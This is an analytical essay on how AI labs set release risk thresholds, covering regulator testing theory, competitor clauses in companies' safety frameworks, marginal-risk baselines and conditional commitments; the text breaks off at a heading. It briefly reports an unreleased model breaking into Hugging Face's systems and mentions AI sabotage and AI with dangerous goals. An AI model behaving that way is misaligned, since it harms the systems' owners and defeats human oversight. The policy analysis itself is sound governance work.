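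Suppose AI labs needed approval in the same way, an evaluation cost $10 million, and release was worth $10 billion. The cap would be 0.1%. The danger-score test would then need a cutoff of −1.09, and 86% of safe models would fail. The regulator could do better by requiring a more expensive and more informative evaluation, since the higher cost would raise the cap and the added information would help separate safe models from unsafe ones. The cost of training the model wouldn't count, because the lab has already paid it when it decides whether to apply.

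Competition can move this cap and the lab's own threshold in opposite directions. If being first to market doubles the value of release, the lab has a larger positional cost and, by its own calculation, should accept more risk. But the cap that deters bluffing falls by half, to 0.05%. So a regulator who follows Tetenov takes some account of competitors, but treats a lab's eagerness to release as a reason for a harder test.

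A lab could also get round a cap by repeating tests until it got the result it wanted. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of passing each of five independent evaluations, its chance of passing at least one is 4.9%. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the theory to developers who gather evidence over time and stop when they like. It uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that average at most 1 for a bad product, whatever stopping rule the developer uses. A bad product therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 on such a measure.

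A lab could multiply the likelihood ratios from successive independent evaluations and release only once the running product had fallen to 0.01. The probability of a false release would then stay at or below 1%, however many evaluations the lab ran.

The theory fits AI labs imperfectly. Its basic form assumes that the developer knows whether the product is bad, but a lab may not know. Tetenov finds that the cap remains optimal in the worst case for uncertain developers too, at least if test results are normally distributed. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) considers a regulator who knows how product quality varies across developers and sets the threshold to minimise a combination of both errors. Such a regulator may prefer to tolerate some bluffing. More importantly, the theory needs a regulator who can refuse approval, and a lab that judges its own model is both developer and regulator.

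### Limits that someone fixes in advance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several numerical limits that public authorities set in other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

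Many industries use two risk limits in this way. Between them, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. No saving justifies going above the upper limit. A regulator could treat competitors in AI release as these industries treat cost, letting a lab consider them when a model's risk is between the limits but not when it is above the upper one.

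Koessler and colleagues proposed similar limits for frontier AI. Under one such limit, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to do a given amount of damage could not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. One of their reasons is that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to argue, in hindsight, that its risk is acceptable. A rival's launch can only add to those incentives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how the AI company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability.

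Koessler and colleagues conceded that a company that cannot change a fixed limit may be tempted to produce a low risk estimate instead. Estimates of AI risk were also unreliable in 2024, so they advised companies not to base release decisions on those estimates alone. They recommended that a company instead choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the risk would pass that level. They called regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the acceptable level.

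If a limit of this kind is defined as an *increase* in risk, it still depends on competitors when the baseline includes their models. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by measuring the increase against sources such as search engines and textbooks, and by excluding other advanced AI systems from the baseline. Strictly speaking, this is still a limit on marginal risk, but because rivals can't change the baseline, it works much like a limit on absolute risk.

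More recent proposals try to make the limit testable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recommends dividing the work as aviation does. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, so nobody could adjust that value judgement during the measurement. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate.

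Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system and exclude malicious attacks, so it would not cover the hospital break-in. Very small limits are also hard to verify by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a wider effort to replace qualitative descriptions of risk with probabilities, and says that emerging regulation has made the need for usable criteria more urgent.

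### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known attempt by a lab to bind itself is Anthropic's policy of September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Before release, a level 3 model had to withstand attempts by world-class experts to extract dangerous information from it.

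Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to protect them. It planned to evaluate models at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and to set its tests to trigger early, so that it would not accidentally overshoot a level. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In terms of the formula, the company accepted the positional cost in advance. None of this depended on other labs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies, but described its own as one "we are unilaterally adopting".

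The policy had one exception concerning other developers. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. A commercial rival with weak filters would not have met these conditions.

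However, the policy was a weak commitment, because Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before applying it. Anthropic has since issued seven more versions, including a "comprehensive rewrite" in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that writes its own limit can make changes visible and embarrassing, but it can't commit itself the way Tetenov's regulator does.

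### How far current frameworks state a number

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and none expresses its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

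Some frameworks put a number on severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept, whereas aviation authorities set a limit of one in a billion for a crash. An outsider therefore cannot work out a release threshold from the companies' figures.

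Other numerical thresholds measure capability. Magic, a smaller developer, uses quantitative thresholds on capability benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Such thresholds determine when a lab needs stronger safeguards, but not how well the safeguards must work. None of the twelve frameworks gives a measurable standard for that, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals.

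Promises to stop are also hedged. Four companies share the top score, 50%, for their policies on halting development when safeguards fall short. One of them, xAI, says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

The study scored documents, and a company may be stricter in practice than on paper. It assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and the February 2026 version has since introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Such an estimate becomes a limit only if the company also says which figure would stop a release.

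### If other labs carry on

Judged only by its consequences, a lab's decision to keep to its limit while competitors continue releasing models can look wasteful. It may prevent very little harm, and the lab's users still lose whatever the competitors' models cannot give them.

Williams and colleagues use an analogy to separate consequences from responsibility. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, who would still have had four exposures. One company's precautions would have made the difference only if exactly three of the other four had also protected the worker. If this excused one company, it would excuse all five, although together they caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would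 still hold each company liable.

Williams and colleagues say that labs may face similar liability, though they do not attempt a full legal analysis. The case could be particularly strong against a lab that recognises a risk and installs safeguards, then weakens them because a competitor has none. Such a lab can hardly claim that it did not foresee the harm.

The analogy is limited because every mine did expose the worker. A lab that withholds its model contributes nothing to an attack carried out with a rival's model. If it releases its model and the attacker uses it, the lab has contributed, even though the total harm may be the same. This difference matters to people who think responsibility should govern release, but not to those who care only about the number of victims. No estimate of *h* will settle that disagreement.

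The objection is much weaker if a public authority sets the limit for every lab in its jurisdiction, because a lab's rivals there must then stop at the same limit. A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend as a law than as one company's policy, although rivals outside the jurisdiction remain a problem.

The argument from responsibility is also weaker against the claim that stopping would make the world more dangerous, for instance by letting a careless developer take the lead. A lab that foresees this result and stops anyway is partly responsible for it. Anthropic conceded this in its emergency exception, but only for a reckless state about to cause a catastrophe. Anyone extending the exception to ordinary competitors has to show that falling behind is dangerous and that releasing the model would reduce the danger.

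## The view that the threshold should move with competitors

The best argument for a threshold that moves with competitors is that strict filters prevent little harm when criminals can use a rival's model instead. The filters still cost money, take staff time, and sometimes turn away hospital programmers who want to repair their own software. This argument holds even if falling behind poses no danger.

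Suppose stronger filters reduce the probability that a lab's model is unsafe from 6% to 0.8%, and that releasing an unsafe model causes 1,000 units of harm. With no rival, the filters prevent 52 units of expected harm. If a rival's model would cause 90% of the harm anyway, they prevent only 5.2. Filters that cost 10 units are therefore worth adding in the first case but not in the second. The earlier release thresholds lead to the same choices, because a 6% risk is above the 0.99% threshold without a rival but below the 9.1% threshold with one.

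People who care mainly about a lab's responsibility for its own model may not accept this reasoning. But anyone who judges a release by its consequences would naturally compare it with what happens if the lab withholds its model, when the rival's model still exists. The lab could also spend the 10 units on something that helps more, such as repairing the hospital's software.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, accept marginal risk as a generally sensible approach, partly because catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well. Koessler and colleagues likewise think that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, risk thresholds should usually refer to the increase in risk. They see less reason to use the increase for a danger that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human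 control.

The argument has had the most influence in the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. But it finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines, and that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow. Users may later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

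Other industries also judge new risks against existing ones. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system, such as a railway, to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention it as a precedent for marginal risk, but it gives little support to a lab that wants to match a careless rival, because its benchmark is the best existing practice rather than a competitor with weaker safeguards. Biosecurity is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory may add relatively little risk when several already work with a virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

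### Compared with what?

A marginal risk has no meaning without a baseline. Suppose the chance of a major attack on hospitals is 10% per year once a lab releases its new model. The same release can then look serious or trivial:

| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| Models of 2023 | 3% | 7 points |
| The lab's own last model | 6% | 4 points |
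| A rival's current model | 9% | 1 point |

A lab that allows itself to add at most 2 points may release the model only if it uses the rival's model as the baseline. These figures are invented, but labs do have to choose a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which covers the same ground as Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which kind applies.

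A pre-AI baseline stays fixed while models improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate one. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each step for attackers who don't use language models, relying on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate the same steps for attackers who do use them, and the difference is the marginal risk. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. A pre-AI baseline also becomes more hypothetical every year, since recent attacks increasingly involve AI and are weaker evidence about a world without it.

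With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the starting point for the next. If every new model may add one point to the risk, ten releases can take it from 10% to 20% without any lab breaking the rule. A limit set as a percentage of the baseline is worse because the increases compound. If each release may raise the existing risk by a tenth, 24 releases multiply it by almost ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new language model with others on the market but warns that this could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring increases in risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

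Both baselines are useful. Comparison with a post-AI baseline shows how a lab's own release would change the risk, while comparison with a pre-AI baseline shows how much risk all releases have added together. A lab that reports only the first figure can be right about each of its models while the total risk becomes intolerable. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about shifting baselines, citing Alaga and Chen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* asks developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable.

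A lab that uses a rival's model as its baseline must still decide whether to count the rival's unreleased models. Koessler and colleagues fear that counting them could lead each company to act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### The competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* is a passage in a safety framework that lets the framework's requirements change with what other developers do. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives those passages as of that date.

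| Company | Trigger | What may change | Limits in the clause | Disclosure in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer has a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Safeguards required for that capability | No meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's | Public acknowledgement, plus information to show that OpenAI's safeguards are more protective |
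| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Required safeguards | None | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI; a case to the US government for regulation |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Recommended security level | None | None |
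| Meta | The harmful scenario could occur without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk | None | None |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models, already offer the capability | The risk level Microsoft assigns to the model | None | None |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give comparable help | Whether the model crosses a capability threshold | None | None |

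Under the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, a rival may lead the lab to weaken the protections required for a model that has already crossed a capability threshold. Under the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, a rival's model may keep the new one from crossing the threshold at all. The second approach is harder for outsiders to notice, because the lab never has to announce that it has relaxed anything.

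### Lowering the required safeguards

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It sets two capability thresholds: High, where a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, where it opens a new route. OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for a capability only if it can first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a model at either level for that capability without comparable safeguards.

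OpenAI then has to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information supporting its claim that they are more protective.

In the formula, requiring confirmation rather than a forecast means that *q*, the probability that a less protected rival model is available, must be close to 1. The condition on overall risk requires *h*, the share of harm that would happen anyway, to be close to 1 as well, so that the remaining cost, $(1-h)\,C_{FR}$, is small. The positional cost *K* plays no part, so OpenAI does not permit itself to weaken safeguards merely because it is losing customers.

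The condition on overall risk can be stricter than the formula. In the filter example, weaker filters save 10 units and add 5.2 units of expected harm, so a lab that minimises total cost would choose them. But OpenAI would have to keep the stronger filters if it regarded 5.2 units as a meaningful increase, however much money the weaker ones saved.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival's filters stop 40% of harmful requests, OpenAI's have to stop more than 40%. If the rival has published a model whose users can remove every safeguard, almost any filter is more protective, so only the condition on overall risk offers much protection.

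The trigger also covers a rival that has developed a model but not released it. Outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless someone steals it, so any harm from misuse of OpenAI's model would add to the total, and OpenAI could hardly meet the condition on overall risk.

A less-discussed passage in the same framework describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks and the safeguards themselves. It also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of other companies' models and any public evidence of how they are protected. The framework does not apply the competitor clause's four conditions to this review, so a rival's model could influence OpenAI's judgement without public acknowledgement or rigorous confirmation.

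Anthropic's clause, introduced in October 2024 and kept in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, is looser in several respects. It applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its required safeguards, reasoning that it would add little risk itself.

Here a forecast can be enough, so *q* may be below 1. This makes a large difference in the filter example, where the stronger filters are worth using unless the lab is about 90% sure that the rival's model will be available. If that chance is 50%, the filters prevent almost 29 units of harm at a cost of 10. The word "imminently" excludes distant rivals, but Anthropic gave no figure for how sure it had to be.

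Anthropic also assumed that the increase in risk would be small in this situation, whereas OpenAI has to assess it each time. Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the developer whose conduct triggered the change. However, it required that the rival pose "a serious risk for the world". Unlike OpenAI, it also committed to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite has since replaced version 2.2.

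A rule that makes a lab cautious about its own model can have the opposite effect when applied to a rival's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to treat its own model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it, which leads to stronger safeguards. Applying the same presumption to a rival's model would make it easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards, because any rival model it couldn't rule out would count as dangerous. OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring rigorous confirmation, whereas Anthropic's clause on competitors did not specify a standard of proof.

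Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it wrote in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but version 3.0 still describes some measures as having much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind may also adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* interprets version 3.0 more broadly, as letting Google DeepMind justify deployment decisions by comparison with competitors, and marks it down for this.

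Security here mainly means protecting a model's weights from theft. Substitution is most convincing in this case, because a thief who can download an equally capable model has little to gain from stealing one. Nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it, so *q* stays at 1. The same isn't true of a rival's online service, which the rival can change or withdraw.

### Writing the comparison into the threshold

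Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this makes the substitution share a yes-or-no test. If any other available model would be enough for the attack, the new model isn't critical, regardless of its capabilities.

Under Meta's test, the order of release matters a great deal. The first model that lets a small group build a dangerous pathogen is critical, but an equally capable second model is not, because the group could use the first. If both models were already available, neither would be uniquely enabling, although removing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Meta also has lower thresholds, called high and moderate, which depend on how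 far a model helps someone towards the scenario. Below the critical level, Meta considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it, which is closer to weighing the two costs of error against each other.

When Microsoft assesses whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, one factor it considers is how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. That baseline rises each time somebody publishes a stronger open model, so a model that would be rated high one year might be rated medium the next, with the same abilities and safeguards.

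Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". If "existing tools" means search engines and textbooks, the baseline is pre-AI and competitors' models don't affect it. If the phrase includes chatbots, the threshold rises as competitors release better ones. Williams and colleagues count Amazon among the six companies because the second interpretation is possible.

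OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and apply their competitor clauses only afterwards, when deciding how much protection the model needs. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons, as METR quotes it, refers to harm beyond a "baseline without generative AI". A rival's release can't prevent a model from crossing either threshold. Unlike Meta's test, this approach at least preserves a record that the model is dangerous by a fixed standard.

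### Whether OpenAI's clause survives

The competitor clause remained in force after OpenAI published another framework in May 2026. The newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it contains no competitor clause. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, and the document provides no exception for a rival's conduct. It also retains the 2021 baseline for help to novices with biological and chemical weapons. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, applies alongside the newer document, and OpenAI's announcement (2026) called it "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

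In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the change to two events. OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the old document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

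The old thresholds nevertheless remained in use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework's Critical threshold to the new model. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework" for the safety evidence it wants before continuing major training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The competitor clause of April 2025 therefore formally remains in effect, and OpenAI has not made clear whether it will keep it.

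### Comparison under the EU Code of Practice

A company can write its own competitor clause but may not be free to use it everywhere. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's rules on comparison are different for security and safety.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based largely on the Code, shows how the security rule works. A developer needs robust protection against theft unless its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. An equally capable open model isn't enough, so the rule is stricter than Google DeepMind's clause, which can apply when the models' capabilities are about the same. The rule also limits the comparison to open-weight models, for which the substitution argument is strongest.

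Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to permit comparison with open models for security, but that it is less clear whether a developer may use such a comparison to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters against misuse. They find the AI Act itself ambiguous on this question. A lab that weakened its filters in Europe because a rival had none could not be confident that it was complying.

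The Code reduces testing and reporting for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. This may sound like a competitor clause, but it doesn't permit a more dangerous model or weaker filters. In METR's example, a developer whose model qualifies does not have to give independent evaluators access to it, and can skip the full reassessment otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, such a model likewise doesn't need a six-monthly update of its safety report.

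The comparison, like a rival's clean safety record, is a reason to think the model is safe. It does not raise the release threshold, whereas a competitor clause can.

### What the clauses leave out

None of the six companies states a probability in its clause. OpenAI must be able to confirm the rival's conduct "rigorously", and Anthropic's clause required a rival to be on track to pass a threshold "imminently", but an outsider can't tell from either term whether the company needs to be 80% or 99% sure. The 83% figure in the danger-score example depended on the assumed costs of error, so a lab would have to estimate its own costs to find the right probability.

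The clauses contain no cost ratio either. OpenAI must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and Anthropic expected its contribution to be "small", but neither company specified how many more deaths or how much more damage would exceed the limit. Two people at the same company could therefore disagree about whether the clause applies even if they agreed on every fact about a rival.

The companies also do not explain how they would compare two models. According to Williams and colleagues, a lab has to establish that the rival's model has reached the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the lab's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. They found no method in the frameworks for establishing any of these. A lab could at least commit in advance to running the same tests on both models and publishing the scores. Others could then check whether the two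 models are comparable, though this would not settle how much harm the rival's model replaces.

The clauses also account for the harm that rivals would cause anyway but not the benefits they would provide anyway. A lab that accepts the marginal-risk argument when it permits weaker safeguards should also accept it when a rival's well-protected model calls for a lower, stricter release threshold, but none of these clauses would require that.

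## The view that the threshold should tighten when others tighten

The same arithmetic that loosens a lab's threshold when a rival is careless tightens it when the rival is cautious. In the earlier example, a rival's model would replace 90% of both the harm and the benefit, and waiting carries a positional cost of 10. If the rival is certain to release, the lab's release threshold is 9.9%. If the rival holds its model back until it has strong safeguards, or is too far behind to have a comparable model, *q* falls to zero and the threshold returns to 0.99%. The lab can then wait without another model causing the same harm or anyone overtaking it.

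A lab could apply this rule privately by recalculating its threshold whenever a rival acts. Supporters of *conditional commitments* want the lab to announce the rule in advance, as a promise to meet a safety standard if, or as long as, stated facts about other developers hold. The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a public promise might change it, because a rival that expects the lab to match its restraint has more reason to hold back.

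### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs have finished equally capable models, and each can release at once or spend six months on stronger safeguards. One early release causes 10 units of expected harm, and a second adds only 1, because 90% of its harm would happen anyway. If only one lab releases early, it gains 8 units from its lead and the other lab loses 8. Each lab's payoff also counts all the harm, whichever lab causes it. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

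| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −18, −2 |
| **A releases early** | −2, −18 | −11, −11 |

A does best to match B. If B waits, waiting gives A 0 instead of −2, and if B releases, releasing gives A −11 instead of −18. Both labs waiting and both labs releasing are therefore stable outcomes, and both labs prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it is at least 78% sure that B will. Two labs that each put the other's restraint at 70% would both release and lose 11, although both would be better off if both waited. If each could verify that the other was waiting, neither would have a reason to release.

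The problem is harder if the labs count only part of the harm. If each counts half, a lab that releases alone now gains 3, a lab that waits alone loses 13, and if both release, each loses 5.5. Each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Simply knowing that the other lab is waiting doesn't solve it, because a lab gains by releasing while the other waits.

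A conditional promise can solve this problem if each lab can quickly detect a breach. If B will wait only as long as A does, and can follow A at once, A never gets a lead. A then chooses between both labs waiting, which gives it 0, and both releasing, which gives it −5.5, so it waits. B's threat to follow is credible because, if A releases, B gets −5.5 by following and −13 by waiting. The promise can work even if detection takes some time. If the value of a lead builds up evenly over the six months, A gains from breaking the promise only if it can stay ahead for more than four months.

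An unconditional promise works less well in this case. If A will wait whatever B does, B gains 3 by releasing early and nothing by waiting. This is a serious objection to a fixed limit that one lab sets for itself, because the lab can then no longer reward a rival for holding back. But even a conditional promise would not restrain a rival that gave the harm no weight, because that rival would profit from any lead, however short.

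### Why Anthropic stopped promising alone

Anthropic moved towards conditional commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). It explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, but Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever the others did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer contribute to safety research. This is the cell in the table where A waits and B releases. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

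This account makes the older policy sound more unconditional than it was, since the policy had contained a competitor clause since October 2024.

Anthropic's announcement also said that its evidence was often too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. If such evidence is a fifth as probable from an unsafe model as from a safe one, a model with a 20% prior probability of being unsafe now has a 4.8% probability. A lab with a threshold of 0.99% would withhold it, while a government that put the cost ratio at 10 to 1 would see no reason to intervene.

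Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest of its five levels of security against theft "currently not possible".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For some dangers, the two are nearly the same. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its existing filters and access controls, and it expects to meet the industry standard on its own. It also expects to meet the standard on its own for AI systems that could carry out sabotage from positions of trust.

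The difference is much larger for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced groups could get round their safeguards or misuse stolen weights, which would probably require security around RAND's fourth level. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

The difference is also large for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic itself plans to log and monitor all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and pursue ambitious security research, but it says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

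Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the change reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches can lead to the same safeguards when the facts about rivals are clear, but only the older default keeps the strict safeguards when those facts are unclear.

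### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the conditional commitments and describes three scenarios. The scenarios have not changed through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The last row of the table shows a situation outside all three scenarios.

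| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Promised delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As long as needed, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Until Anthropic matches them |
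| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily any |
| A close race with poorly protected competitors | No scenario applies | Nothing specific | None |

The first two rows follow the logic of the game. If Anthropic leads, no rival can overtake it during a short delay, and if its rivals are careful, it won't be the only one slowed by caution. But one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. If five rivals each have an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

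In the close race of the last row, an extra safeguard may prevent little harm and cause Anthropic to lose its position, so the cost formula would also loosen the threshold. But the total risk is likely to be highest in such a race.

Anthropic partly addressed the gap with version 3.1, in April 2026. It added that Appendix A doesn't prevent the company from taking other cautious action, and that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This leaves the decision open, so rivals can't rely on it as they could on a promise.

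The policy requires Anthropic to explain its decision if it goes ahead in such a race, judges the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own low marginal risk. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must publish this analysis in its Risk Reports but may redact parts of it.

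If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The board or the Trust can therefore refuse, although the Trust's independence is limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

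### Karnofsky's defence and two replies

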